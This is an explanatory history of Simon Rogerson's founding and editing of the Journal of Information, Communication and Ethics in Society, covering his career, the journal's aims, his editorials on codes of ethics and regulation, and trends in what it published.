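# Simon Rogerson as founding editor of the Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society

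## Who is Simon Rogerson, and how did he come to start a journal?

Simon Rogerson is a British computer professional who moved into academia in 1983 and became Europe's first professor of computer ethics in 1998. He founded the Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society (JICES), a quarterly on the social and ethical effects of computers and networks, and edited it for nineteen volumes, until the end of 2021. Seven years before the journal, he had set up a research centre in Leicester and started a conference series with the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum.

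Computer and information ethics is the study of moral questions raised by computing and by how people create, use and control information. Some are old questions in a new setting, such as who may read a patient's records or who is responsible for the damage when a system fails. Others concern whole societies, such as what happens to people without access to a technology that everyone else relies on. In *Cyberspace*, an article for Times Higher Education, Rogerson and Bynum (1995) described the field as new but already well established in the United States, where it had its own journals, conferences, research centres, textbooks and university courses. In Britain, they pointed to Rogerson's centre, which was then a few months old.

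The editor-in-chief of such a journal decides what it publishes, rejecting plainly unsuitable manuscripts, sending the rest to specialists for review, and ruling on the reviewers' often conflicting advice. The editor also usually sets the journal's scope, recruits its editorial board, and chooses who runs special issues, which cover one theme or conference and generally have guest editors. Someone who takes over an established journal inherits most of this, but a founder has to persuade people to send good work to an unknown journal, so the founder's contacts matter a great deal.

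### From Thorn to Leicester

Rogerson graduated in computational science from the University of Dundee in 1972 and went straight to Thorn Lighting as a programmer. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Rogerson, 2022), he rose to senior systems analyst there, became technical systems manager at Thorn EMI in 1976, and was its computer services manager from 1981 to 1983. He then left to be a senior lecturer at Leicester Polytechnic, which later became De Montfort University.

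Rogerson's job was to give final-year and master's students some sense of how computing went in practice. In an interview for ACM Computers & Society's *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, he recalled that in industry he had seen little success and a lot of failure, which he thought was typical for anyone in the trade at the time. By the early 1990s he had concluded that this was because developers looked at their systems "with a very narrow perspective". While searching for something broader, he came across the writings of Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher whose textbook *Computer Ethics* had appeared in 1985. It struck him that he, a practical man, was looking outwards for solutions while academics, mostly philosophers, were looking inwards to explain what they observed, and he said he was "hooked".

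One of his examples from 1995 illustrates the "narrow perspective". Users and managers often engage in a good deal of political manoeuvring when they negotiate over what a new system will cost and do. A developer who treats the outcome as a purely technical specification will not notice whose interests lost out. Rogerson called such moments "ethical hot spots" and wanted organisations to look for them from the company's mission statement through to the working system.

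Rogerson told the story of his conversion more than fifteen years later. The award dates from 2005, but in the interview he mentions that he has just returned from teaching a summer school in Gdańsk, which his CV dates to July 2009. His list of publications fits what he remembered. Up to 1994 he wrote about project skills, the teaching of systems analysis and the strategic planning of information systems; from 1995 ethics takes up more and more of the list. His teaching changed at about the same time, though less suddenly than the interview suggests. Short (2021), in *Papers of Simon Rogerson, Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics*, a post for De Montfort's Special Collections, describes a final-year module on systems development, part of a degree that began in 1990, in which Rogerson already covered responsibility, integrity, confidentiality and impartiality. In October 1994 he developed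 a module called Computer Ethics, the first on ethics in the School of Computing Sciences.

Rogerson launched the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR) in the last days of March 1995 at the first ETHICOMP, a conference on the ethical and social effects of computing. *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995), a Times Higher Education news item of 7 April, describes the centre's plans as they stood then and does not mention a journal. The centre was offering to help companies carry out an "ethical audit" of their information systems, and it planned research, consultancy, education and training. Its topics included privacy, fraud, obscenity, the devaluing of jobs and a possible gulf between people with information and people without. The item also reports that delegates from 14 countries agreed in principle to set up a global network of such centres, and that Rogerson was working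 on this with Bynum, who directed the Research Center on Computing and Society at Southern Connecticut State University.

Proceedings listed on Rogerson's CV show that ETHICOMP then met in Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Poland and Portugal between 1996 and 2002. De Montfort University's *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility projects* gives the purpose of the series as an "inclusive forum" for the ethical and social issues of information and communication technology (ICT), the name Rogerson generally uses for computers, networks and the systems built on them. This included bringing philosophers and engineers together, and Rogerson has long argued that the field has to be interdisciplinary. He took up the chair in computer ethics in 1998.

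### Guest editor in other people's journals

Papers from the ETHICOMP conferences appeared in printed proceedings, and a selection appeared in other people's journals. Rogerson learned to edit by putting together those selections.

He began in 1996 by editing an issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics* with Bynum, titled "Global Information Ethics", which collected papers from ETHICOMP95. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argued in their introduction that the papers together offered the arguments and concepts for a new, global development in computer ethics. That is a bigger claim than guest editors usually make for a batch of conference papers. Keith Miller and Mariarosaria Taddeo reprinted the introduction in a 2017 collection on the ethics of information technologies.

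The next year he edited a feature on information ethics for *Business Ethics: A European Review*. It held five papers from "a recent European conference", very probably the ETHICOMP of 1996, and a three-page introduction by Rogerson. The journal's readers were interested in how companies behave and not especially in computers. It described information ethics to them as a field that aims to bring technology and human values together so that the technology protects those values and does not damage them. Also in 1997 Rogerson introduced a special section on ethics in the *Australian Journal of Information Systems*, whose readers studied the use of computers in organisations.

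In 2000 he edited an issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, a specialist journal whose editorial board he had joined two years earlier. He titled the issue "Look to the future of the information society" and wrote a one-page introduction.

Before he had a journal of his own, Rogerson had collected papers as a guest editor for specialists in research ethics, business ethicists, information systems researchers and philosophers of computing. By the end of 2001 he also sat on five editorial boards. As a guest editor, he had to fit the papers to the interests of each journal's readers, and someone else decided how many pages he got and whether there would be a second issue. These limits seem the most likely practical reason for starting a new journal, although this is an inference from the sequence of events. Rogerson does not give this reason in his CV or in the 2009 interview.

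From 2004 to 2013, Rogerson also co-edited a separate publication called *The ETHICOMP Journal*. JICES should have been enough if he had simply wanted an outlet for the ETHICOMP conference, so he seems to have intended it from early on to be more than that.

### The launch, 2002 to 2003

Rogerson dates his editorship from 2002, but almost everyone else dates the journal from 2003. The current publisher's site, Emerald Publishing's *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, gives 2003 as the starting year, as does *IOE Researcher Diana Koroleva Joins Editorial Team*, a notice from the HSE Institute of Education in Moscow about a new associate editor.

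Rogerson's CV is not fully reliable on dates. He lists himself as co-director of ETHICOMP until 2015, but Short and *Rogerson Simon*, a biographical note from the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), both give 2013. The CV and the INSEIT note also differ by a year on when he won the Namur Award, a prize for work on the social implications of information technology. He also lists the whole editorship under Emerald, although Emerald was not the first publisher. The 2002 date could be another slip.

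It probably is not, because an editor has to start work well before a first issue can appear, and the CV also lists "Information Society - The Reality", by N. Ben Fairweather and Rogerson, on pages S3 and S4 of a supplement to volume 1, dated 2002. It is odd for a supplement to come out before its volume. The obvious explanation is that it was a launch issue to show to possible authors and subscribers, and two pages at the very front look like an introduction to it. dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists the four regular issues of 2003 under *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society, Volume 1*, but no supplement, so for now the CV is the only evidence that it existed. Rogerson lists another supplement for 2004, in which he and six colleagues gave their opinions on society's dependence on technology.

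Texas A&M University Libraries' catalogue entry, *Journal of information, communication & ethics in society*, dates the first regular print issue, volume 1, issue 1, to January 2003. It lists the publisher as Troubadour Publishing of Market Harborough, a small town about fifteen miles from Leicester, and quotes the cover's description of "an interdisciplinary international journal" on the social and ethical impacts of new media and ICT. Rogerson had thus gone to a local firm. He was directing CCSR at the time and had just spent a year or so as acting head of his department.

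Rogerson and Fairweather also wrote the first article, six pages on how ICT makes the world's cultures more alike. Fairweather was Rogerson's regular co-author in these years, on electronic voting, patient records and the ethical attitudes of computing professionals. The CV and the contents list credit him only as an author, which is not enough to call him a founding editor, but he may have helped to run the journal. He helped write the piece at the front of the 2002 supplement, the first article of 2003, and a paper on biometric identification that begins on page 3 of the first issue of 2004, and editors often write in those places. Some pages are also unaccounted for, since dblp's first article starts on page 7 and ten or twelve pages are missing between one issue and the next. Editorials and notices would normally fill such gaps, and they would include the editors' names.

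Troubadour did not keep the journal long. Emerald had taken it over by July 2007, perhaps only shortly before. In a post on his website dated 30 July, titled *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, Andy Miah (2007) described the journal as "Now published by Emerald", and the "now" suggests a recent change. Miah, an academic who now holds a chair at the University of Salford, had no obvious reason to get this wrong. The library of Daystar University in Kenya also has a double issue from 2007 under Emerald's name. This is weaker evidence, because Emerald also took over the back issues and now claims copyright even on those from 2003, so its name on an old issue does not show who first printed it. The transfer moved the journal from a small local press to a large academic publisher that could sell it to university libraries in bundles with other titles.

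### The handover

Rogerson retired from his university post in 2010 but continued to edit the journal for another eleven years, and he was still making plans for it near the end. In *Guest editorial*, the introduction to the September 2021 issue, Ess (2021) calls him Chief Editor and credits him with starting a collaboration with the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society, in early 2019. The papers in that issue came from an AoIR conference, and Ess described it as the first of a new series of joint issues.

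The last issue of 2021 included Rogerson's article "For the record: The evolution of acceptable digital technology". INSEIT dates the end of his editorship to that December, and his CV lists him as editor emeritus, an honorary title, from 2022. According to Emerald Publishing's contents page, the first issue of 2022 opens with a study of tweets about the pandemic and the 2020 American presidential election, rather than a note on his departure.

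Emerald names Jenifer Sunrise Winter as editor but doesn't say when she was appointed. The site lists her even beside an issue from 2003, so it evidently shows the current editor on every back issue. A reasonable guess is that she took over at the start of 2022. Winter is a professor at the University of Hawaiʻi, where she works on data governance and on the policy and ethics of big data and artificial intelligence. Before her academic career she spent several years at a listener-programmed radio station, which, according to her faculty page, is partly where her interest in empowering citizens came from. She and Rogerson had already written a paper together on information systems ethics, with Keith Miller and a fourth author, which JICES published in 2019.

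A researcher looking into the journal's founding would start with Rogerson's papers, which he gave to De Montfort University in Leicester in 2021 (reference D/102). They run from his time at Thorn in the 1970s to his 2021 book, and The National Archives' *Catalogue description research and teaching notes, conference papers, reports, press cuttings* summarises them in its title. Neither that description nor Short's announcement mentions the journal, but the collection may include letters to Troubadour or early editorial lists, which could settle what the 2002 supplement was and what Fairweather did. Rogerson sorted and listed the papers himself before donating them, so even there a researcher will start from his own arrangement of the material.

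## What kind of journal did Rogerson want?

Rogerson wanted a journal that practitioners could use and that didn't belong to any single discipline. The nearest thing to an official statement of this is JICES's *Call for Papers*, which gives the aim as "thoughtful dialogue" about the wider social and ethical issues in planning, developing, implementing and using new media and ICT. The call is undated, but its author guidelines are on Emerald's website, so it dates from after the journal's move to that publisher. It lists Fairweather as an editor alongside Rogerson, so he was helping to run the journal at least by then.

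### What the aims let in

The four activities in the aim follow a system through its life. Planning covers decisions made before anyone writes code, such as whether a health service should attempt a single national computer system. Development covers the conduct of programmers and their managers, and so brings in the literature on professional ethics. Implementation is when an organisation puts a system to work and its staff and clients have to live with it. Use covers everyone else, from citizens using a government website to people who share films illegally. Complaints about computers mostly concern use, because that is where the harm shows. Rogerson thought the trouble often started much earlier, so it made sense to include the earlier stages.

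The call is just as permissive about method. Papers may be transdisciplinary, interdisciplinary or from a single discipline, and the editors welcome cultural and geographical diversity. The suggested topics run from digital identity to the ecological effects of ICT, and authors may propose others. The editors' one real preference is for papers that combine ethics or social impacts with new empirical research, which are "particularly welcome".

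From 2014 the journal also had a format for its "dialogue". In an introduction whose abstract is on PhilPeople, Rogerson announced that JICES would periodically invite a leading scholar to write on a topic and others in the field to respond. In a 2017 issue, for example, Oliver Burmeister argued for a global code of practice for computing professionals. Don Gotterbarn and Keith Miller listed where they agreed and disagreed, Declan Brady described what a European federation of professional societies was doing, and David Kreps discussed the responsibilities of corporations. In the accompanying *Editorial* (2017), Rogerson questioned whether such a code would have much practical effect.

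### Should the field belong to philosophy?

In the ACM Computers & Society interview, Rogerson said opinions about the field ranged from a "philosophical-only position" to a broad interdisciplinary one, which he firmly supported. He argued that the problems people face in the world call for skills from several disciplines, and that because ICT is part of that world, the study of its ethics must be interdisciplinary too.

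This alone does not prove much. Cancer also calls for several disciplines, but that doesn't mean every cancer journal should publish sociology. Philosophers could analyse concepts in their own journals, social scientists could report fieldwork in theirs, and people building systems could read both. The argument also requires the premise that people who build systems generally read neither, which Rogerson drew from his career in industry. He said in the interview that the work was too important to stay in "the dusty corridors of academia". The master's students at his Gdańsk summer school all worked full-time in the industry, and many of them told him they had never thought about how their work might harm people or the environment. This is a teacher's anecdote about his own course, but it suggests that these students first needed someone to raise the subject.

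The philosophical view is stronger than the interview suggests. A survey can show how many employees dislike monitoring at work, but not whether the monitoring wrongs them. To answer that, researchers have to work out what privacy is and why it matters, and if they mean different things by the word, nobody can compare their results. An editor can also judge a philosophical paper by a fairly clear standard, which is whether its conclusion follows, its terms are consistent and it answers the known objections. An editor who accepts surveys, legal analyses and design methods needs a different standard for each, and a reviewer trained in another field can miss weak work. In *20 years of ETHICOMP*, Stahl and Ess (2015) acknowledged a related problem at the conference Rogerson co-founded, where the mix of disciplines makes for interesting debates but can also cause misunderstandings.

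In practice the two positions are closer than they sound in the interview. According to its *Aims and scope*, *Ethics and Information Technology* aims to advance the dialogue between moral philosophy and ICT, but it is also open to legal studies, anthropology and public administration. Moral philosophy is always part of that dialogue, whereas it need not be in JICES. Rogerson called work on conceptual foundations "essential", provided that it helps technology to benefit people and do no harm. He objected to scholars who use the field to exhibit their "intellectual cleverness". His standard is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but it gives reviewers little help, because nobody can tell from a manuscript whether it will do any good.

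### What he wrote in his own journal

The journal's first article, *The Problems of Global Cultural Homogenisation in a Technologically Dependant World* (Fairweather and Rogerson, 2003), was a statement of policy. It began with the economics of software. Most of a program's cost is in writing and testing it, so extra copies are cheap to sell and one supplier tends to dominate each market. Adapting the program for another country often costs little by comparison, which makes the market global. The adaptation is often imperfect, so users elsewhere may see dates in the American order, with the month before the day. Worldwide advertising and the dominance of English on the internet also encourage homogenisation.

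The second half is about responsibility. If people only have a duty to do what they can, distance used to be a good excuse for not helping, and technology has weakened it. Fairweather and Rogerson believed that some obligations now reach further than before, though they did not think that being able to help always creates a duty. They looked for a source of moral guidance on that scale and found a fault in each candidate. National laws lag behind the technology and contradict one another. International associations favour people who can afford the fees and flights, and opinion polls collect views on matters people have never considered. Open debate favours people with postgraduate degrees and time to write scholarly papers, who probably include most of the journal's own authors.

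They concluded that people could not wait for a perfect process and had to act on "interim proposals", criticising them along the way. JICES was supposed to help by bringing such proposals to a wider audience, and was not to be "just about empty intellectual debate". The article itself owes a good deal to philosophers. Its link between duty and ability has a Kantian heritage, and "policy vacuums", its term for the gaps that slow legislation leaves, comes from James Moor.

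The article ends with a sample proposal of ten principles of socially responsible IT management from a book by Michael Erbschloe, including fair pay for IT workers and proper recycling of old computers. Fairweather and Rogerson gave no argument for these principles and allowed that other considerations might be equally important. They also referred readers to a forthcoming paper by Fairweather subtitled "Why Incomplete Codes of Ethics are Worse than None at All", which is awkward because their own list was admittedly incomplete.

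Twelve years later, in *Future vision*, Rogerson (2015) asked how much had been learned about how ICT is created and used, and how far academia, industry and government had come together to deal with its effects. He answered "very little" to both. Part of his evidence was a special edition on ethics of *ITNOW*, the magazine of BCS, the British professional body for computing. He found nothing new in it, and was disheartened that one contributor was calling in 2014 for much the same things as he had in 1995. He also looked at the closing summaries of four European research projects. Only one, ETICA, seemed to have had any immediate effect outside research, through policymaking, and there was little sign that any of the four had built on earlier projects.

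This is thin evidence for a verdict on twenty years. A members' magazine is an odd place to look for the state of a research field, and a closing summary is written too early to record most of a project's effects. Rogerson himself noted that some would think it unreasonable to expect practical results from two or three years' work. The article is more useful as a guide to his standards, since he judged research by whether it changed what practitioners did.

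He thought things were getting worse by that standard, because he saw academics increasingly treating the subject within one discipline and talking less with industry. He was especially critical of the teaching, writing that philosophers' lectures on the nuances of ethical theory were "inappropriate" for ICT students and would only make committed technologists more defensive. He preferred exercises and practical tools such as SoDIS, a procedure he had written about with Gotterbarn. SoDIS extends a project's risk analysis beyond schedule, budget and function to people whom the usual analysis leaves out. His evidence that students learn better this way was his own experience and a chapter he had co-written.

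*Future vision* also contains three haiku, which Rogerson included to show the value of crossing disciplines. One ends "Actions not words count". The seven-point plan at the end of the article does not quite meet that standard. The first five points are to survey who is doing what and put them in touch. The sixth is to develop a new vision that industry and government will accept, and the seventh is to challenge complacency. Rogerson did not say how anyone would do either.

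Rogerson complained about single-discipline work, but the call for papers accepts it, most likely because he wanted the journal as a whole to be interdisciplinary without requiring every paper to be. The invited papers with responses fit this explanation, because each respondent could write from a single specialism while readers still got several.

Some of the barriers he wanted to remove were between academics. In *Information systems ethics*, Rogerson, Miller and colleagues (2019) reported a serious lack of ethical research in information systems, the discipline that studies computers in organisations, and limited crossover between its researchers and those in computer ethics. The paper came out of a panel at a 2017 information systems conference, so they had first made their case to the researchers they hoped to persuade. Stahl and colleagues (2014) had already argued that part of the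 problem lay in computer ethics itself. They thought "responsible research and innovation", an approach in which researchers and funders consider a project's consequences while it is still under way, might make up for some of the field's limitations.

Rogerson also wrote about the ethics of academic publishing itself. In *Trustworthy publishing* (2016), he argued that it depends on trust between authors, publishers and readers who now deal with one another online and often never meet, which leaves it exposed to plagiarism, falsified data and copyright infringement. The issue opened with an invited paper by Mirjam Curno of the Committee on Publication Ethics, who called for everyone involved to be educated in publication ethics, and Rogerson agreed. Two of the four respondents doubted that the cause lay within publishing. Richard Keeble blamed the commercialisation of universities, and Tricia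 Bertram Gallant blamed a wider failure to create ethical cultures. Rogerson reported both views fairly, but his own conclusion still began with educating authors. In *Academic publishing in the information age* (2017), he used JICES as a case study of the move to online publishing, intended to guide editors trying to reach younger academics.

The abstract of his last article as editor, "For the record" (2021), describes a journal that for nineteen years had captured the broader issues around digital technology and ways of addressing them, and says that established and new scholars need "supportive avenues" for their ideas. It doesn't mention practitioners, who were prominent in his earlier pieces, perhaps only because it is two or three sentences long. Still, keeping a record for scholars is a more modest aim than getting proposals to a wider audience.

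### Do codes of ethics reach the people who write software?

In *Editorial* (2019), headed "Computing by everyone for everyone", Rogerson began with the example of a ten-year-old who had attended Apple's developer conference that June. He argued that cheap hardware, software tools and the internet had opened computing to people with no professional training, and that a code of ethics written by a professional body was unlikely to reach them. He supported this with a count of developers from the market research firm IDC, as he had in the 2017 editorial.

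| | 2017 editorial | 2019 editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Professional developers | 11,005,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Hobbyists | 7,500,000 | 4,300,000 |
| Professional bodies counted | ACM, ACS, BCS | ACM, ACS, BCS, IFIP |
| Members | 188,025 | about 690,000 (implied) |
| Members as a share of developers | 1.0% | 3.09% |

ACM is the main American computing society and ACS the Australian one. The share appears to triple in two years, mainly because the later figure adds IFIP, an international federation of computing societies that accounts for roughly 500,000 people. With only the original three bodies and their 2017 membership, the share would have dropped to about 0.8%. The total probably counts some people twice, since Rogerson said he was ignoring joint memberships. It also includes people who are not working developers, such as ACM's 29,000 student members in 2017. Correcting for either would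 lower the share and so support his case. However, he left out the IEEE, a very large engineering association with its own computing society, which would have raised the share. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that the great majority of the world's developers belong to none of these bodies.

Rogerson inferred from this that the bodies and their codes "have little influence on practical computing", which is a much bigger claim. A code can influence people who never join a professional body, such as students whose universities teach from it. As Rogerson noted in 2015, these bodies often require ethics in a degree before they will accredit it. But members may ignore the code they signed up to, so the 3.09% could understate or overstate the code's influence.

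Rogerson conceded that the figures take no account of how important the systems are or who develops them. This matters because, if members are concentrated in aviation or hospital software, a small share of developers could be responsible for a large share of the possible harm. In 2017 he added that the relation between developers and professional bodies would make "a fascinating research project". In 2019 he repeated the concession but not the suggestion, and followed it immediately with "Nevertheless". To test the claim, somebody would have to find out how many developers have read a code and whether those developers behave differently from the rest.

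Rogerson had helped to develop the code of ethics for software engineering, work for which he received a certificate from the IEEE in 1998, according to his CV on PhilPeople. In 2001 he and his co-authors, Gotterbarn and Miller, published an article presenting the code. The opening article of 2003 praised it for its open drafting and the education that went with it, but admitted that people had written many worthy codes and then ignored them. His position therefore changed less than the statistics suggest. In both editorials he called codes important, but called it "folly" to expect them to resolve unethical practice alone. Others at his old centre had similar doubts. McBride, in *Have IT ethics become if then else statements*, asked whether codes of conduct had failed the IT professional.

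### Compliance, AI governance and education

Rogerson also complained, in nearly identical words in 2015 and 2019, that a "compliance culture" in industry and government was stifling discussion of complex ethical questions. An organisation that has met the formal requirements can stop thinking about the harm it might still do. He had seen this in universities too, and thought it unethical to include ethics in a degree merely to get it accredited.

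In the same 2015 issue as *Future vision*, the philosopher Richard Volkman gave a better explanation of why compliance fails. As Stahl and Ess summarise his paper, ethics concerns what people care about, and someone who already cares needs no outside pressure. Teachers should therefore help students see for themselves what matters, and should choose theories that encourage an open mind. Rogerson had come to distrust compliance through practice, and Volkman gave him a philosophical reason for that distrust. Volkman's paper also suggests that Rogerson was too quick to exclude philosophers from the classroom.

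In the 2019 editorial he applied the same thinking to artificial intelligence. He argued that regulation always lags behind development, so by the time people agree on a control, the technology has moved on by several generations and the control is likely to be ineffective. He saw AI governance as the latest case, with so many opinions and vested interests that the debate dragged on "while AI marches onwards". He gave no example of a rule that had come too late. His argument is also stronger against rules tied to one technique than against general ones, such as a duty to test a system before releasing it or to compensate people it harms.

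His remedy was practical ethics education for everyone involved: strategists, developers, operators and users. He suggested accessible examples of good and bad practice, interactive case studies of failed systems, and a "universal charter for computing" that would underpin teaching from childhood. He had written the essay to be translated into Japanese for an introductory textbook on information ethics, which may explain why it is so broad. After leaving the journal, Rogerson made the same case in an article for BCS, arguing that everyone is now a technologist "to a lesser or greater degree".

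Education has one advantage over regulation here, because a habit of asking who might get hurt does not go out of date with the software. But education is also slow, and a universal charter would raise the problem Fairweather and Rogerson failed to solve in 2003, of who gets to write moral guidance for the whole world. Teaching is even less able to meet Rogerson's last demand in the editorial, that people in computing be free to challenge questionable orders from IT leaders without suffering for it. A course can give a programmer the confidence to object, but she also needs an enforced law or company policy to protect her job.

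## What did the journal publish under him?

JICES published 18 papers in 2003 and 33 in 2021, Rogerson's last year as editor. Over those years, it published less on open-source software and began to cover artificial intelligence. It covered unequal access to technology from the start and devoted whole issues to it in 2003, 2009 and 2020.

### The first year

Five of the 18 papers published in 2003 were about getting computers and networks to people who lacked them. Four of these made up the second issue, so Rogerson had probably planned it around the theme. Annalee Babb wrote about the Caribbean, Daryl Martyris about low-cost access in rural areas, and Warigia Bowman and Arifa Khandwalla about the lessons of public access in the United States. The philosopher Herman Tavani reflected on the ethics of the "digital divide", the gap between people with access and people without it.

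Four more papers dealt with hackers and with the ownership of software and data. The last issue had two on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf examined its ethical issues, while Richard Spinello wanted to let the market decide its future. The other nine papers in dblp's list are harder to group. They include one by the sociologist David Lyon on airport surveillance after September 11, and one by John Weckert and Yeslam Al-Saggaf on whether online cultural imperialism is an ethical issue.

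The abstracts for the third issue, on Emerald Publishing's site, show that the methods varied as much as the subjects. Usability engineers, who try to make software easier to use, had no professional code of ethics, so Oliver Burmeister and Weckert applied to four cases the software engineering code that Rogerson had helped to write. Patricia McGee and Felecia Briscoe studied an academic mailing list to find out whether its members really treated one another as collaborators. Marco Escobar and Michael Best presented Convivo, an internet telephone system for the poor-quality networks common in rural parts of developing countries. A philosophy journal would hardly have published the Convivo paper, since its main ethical decision seems to be whom to build for. JICES published it two issues after Fairweather and Rogerson's opening article, which is entirely argument.

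### What changed by 2021

The table gives the number of papers in nine of the journal's nineteen volumes. It leaves out editorials and introductions but includes invited responses. The last column counts titles about AI, robots, algorithms, voice assistants, or the automatic recognition of faces and emotions. The figures for 2003, 2008, 2009, 2013, 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021 come from dblp's contents lists, and those for 2018 come from a similar bibliography, researchr's *J. Inf., Comm, Ethics in Society*.

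| Year | Papers | On AI, robots or algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 18 | 0 |
| 2008 | 19 | 1 |
| 2009 | 18 | 0 |
| 2013 | 16 | 0 |
| 2015 | 24 | 2 |
| 2018 | 28 | 2 |
| 2019 | 30 | 7 |
| 2020 | 34 | 1 |
| 2021 | 33 | 5 |

The journal rarely published papers on AI until 2015, but did so regularly by 2018 at the latest. AI was never a dominant subject, accounting for 15 of 125 papers from 2018 to 2021. In 2019, the peak year, four of the seven AI items were Agnieszka Landowska's paper on uncertainty in emotion recognition and three responses to it. Counting by title misses some papers, such as Chi Kwok and Ngai Keung Chan's 2021 paper about AI, whose title mentions only "data justice".

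The earlier papers were mostly about machines in general. In 2008 Somparn Promta and Kenneth Himma looked at artificial intelligence from a Buddhist perspective. In 2015 Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm discussed robot ethics using a moral Turing test, a variation on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. From 2018 more of the papers were about systems already in use. Nicol Turner Lee wrote on detecting racial bias in algorithms, and Fabio Bacchini and Ludovica Lorusso argued in 2019 that face recognition reinforces racial discrimination. The papers of 2021 covered smart meters, voice assistants at home and the work of communication professionals. Also that year, Mark Ryan and Bernd Stahl tried to clarify what AI guidelines require of developers and users, and Soraj Hongladarom analysed Thailand's guidelines.

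JICES was not especially early to AI ethics. Ess mentions a 2020 study that compared about 85 sets of AI ethics guidelines. That year, the journal published one paper on algorithms, about how the mainstream media covered them.

The journal published on access much more persistently. A double issue in 2009 had nine papers on social exclusion, including studies of cyber cafés in India and of refugee youth. Another nine in 2020 covered subjects such as Jamaica's short-lived national ID system and disability in the Caribbean. In one of them, Lloyd Levine found that information-based outreach programmes did not close the gap in broadband use in California. The journal also kept publishing on ownership, but the focus shifted from open source, still the subject of two papers in the first issue of 2010, to why people pirate films or textbooks, the usual question by 2018 to 2020.

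The later volumes also contain many more studies of one group in one place, such as fish farmers in Tanzania or small businesses in Indonesia. These gave the editors the empirical work and diversity they had asked for, but the change also meant that some papers, such as one on users' perceptions of online government services, would have fitted just as well in an information systems journal. Philosophers still contributed. Morgan Luck, who in 2009 had considered the morality of disrupting a virtual funeral in an online game, wrote ten years later about the "gamer's dilemma", the puzzle of why players accept virtual murder but not certain other virtual crimes.

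### A checklist for new technologies

In March 2011, JICES published *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies* (Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues, 2010), which Rogerson co-wrote. The paper presented DIODE, a procedure for finding and recording the ethical problems of a new technology, and was one of the journal's most direct attempts to give practitioners something they could use. Harris and colleagues called DIODE a "meta-methodology" because it sets out what to settle and in what order, but lets users choose their own tools for each step.

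DIODE came out of an ethics panel at BCS. People in business and government kept asking the panel about new technologies, and the panel thought these people ought to work out the answers themselves. Most had not been trained to do so, and the panel's members admitted that they hadn't either.

The name stands for definitions, issues, options, decisions and explanations. Suppose a shop wants to put radio tags in its clothes. It first defines the project, the people behind it and the ethical question it needs to answer. It then lists everyone the tags could foreseeably affect, and examines risks and benefits from four points of view: society and the environment, outside parties such as customers and suppliers, the IT profession, and the shop itself. Next it compares its options, and will often choose to go ahead with safeguards. Before deciding, it looks again at the interests of minorities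 and records what would make it reopen the question. Finally it explains the decision to the people concerned, in public where possible. At several points in the checklist, users go back to earlier questions in case their answers have changed.

A government or think tank assessing radio tags in general uses a different checklist. A flowchart links the two checklists by having the shop check whether anyone has recently made a general assessment and, if not, decide whether to proceed without one. This division of labour is sensible, because nobody assessing a technology in the abstract can foresee every use, and a project team rarely has time to think about the technology as a whole.

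Harris and colleagues took their basic list of ethical concerns from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This meant users did not have to choose between ethical theories, but it left gaps, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge. Human rights documents mostly deal with justice between a state and its people, while disputes over a new technology are more likely to be between companies and their customers.

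The evidence that DIODE works was thin. Harris and colleagues reported mostly favourable feedback from early tests, but they gave no worked case and did not say how many testers there were. All the testers already had some grounding in commercial ethics, and several doubted that lay users could teach themselves the method. The paper also includes only extracts from the checklists, so a reader could not have carried out a full assessment from it.

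A deeper difficulty is that DIODE has users weigh benefits against risks but gives no rule for how much harm to a few people a benefit to many can justify, though perhaps no checklist could. Its form, with a space for a tick, initials and a date beside every question, is also vulnerable to the "compliance culture" that Rogerson complained about four years later, although it does ask for reasons when the answer is no.

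### Papers from conferences

Authors could send papers to JICES directly, but many papers came in groups through a guest editor. Somebody other than Rogerson wrote the introduction to seven of the sixteen issues from 2018 to 2021. Conferences were a regular source of papers. The first issue of 2010, which Kai Kimppa edited, collected papers from a conference of the computing federation IFIP. It included a study by Farid Shirazi of how internet filtering in Iran affected female activists and non-governmental organisations, and another by Stahl, Neil McBride and Ibrahim Elbeltagi on whether computer systems in Egyptian local government had brought the emancipation people expected.

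ETHICOMP was the closest of these sources. For its twentieth anniversary in 2015, JICES published a double issue of twelve papers with an introduction by Stahl and Ess, who had chaired the 2014 and 2015 conferences. They considered the papers representative of the conference, so the issue gives a fair idea of what interested its regulars.

Several papers were about the field itself, including Volkman's on compliance and Rogerson's on the future. Randy Connolly and Alan Fedoruk criticised the usual way of teaching computer ethics, in which students list a technology's good and bad impacts. They thought this treats technology as a force acting on society from outside, a view social scientists had abandoned. Stahl and Ess were not fully convinced that most teaching was done this way. Catherine Flick described how ETHICOMP had supported her from the start of her doctorate, and called it a "community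 mentor".

The other papers covered a wide range of topics. Hongladarom asked what would happen to privacy if computers could link brains directly by 2035. William Fleischman wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, rejected every justification for using them, and argued that computer scientists have a responsibility not to build them. Norberto Patrignani and Diane Whitehouse drew on the Slow Food movement to argue for "Slow Tech" that is good for people, clean for the environment and fair to those who make it.

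Aimee van Wynsberghe and Jeroen van der Ham wrote perhaps the best example of what the conference was for. Van der Ham, a computer scientist, wanted to know whether legislation had changed how people used the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. Collecting the data raised ethical problems, since researchers can hardly get informed consent from the site's users, so he brought in van Wynsberghe, an ethicist. Their paper came to focus on those problems and gave practical advice on protecting privacy when collecting data online.

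### The AoIR issue

AoIR, the internet researchers' association, already had a yearly special issue of its conference papers in another journal. In early 2019 Rogerson suggested one in JICES on the ethical and social effects of the internet. He told the association that this would bring its work to computer ethicists and might attract new members. Ess (2020) announced the plan to the journal's readers in *Viewpoint*.

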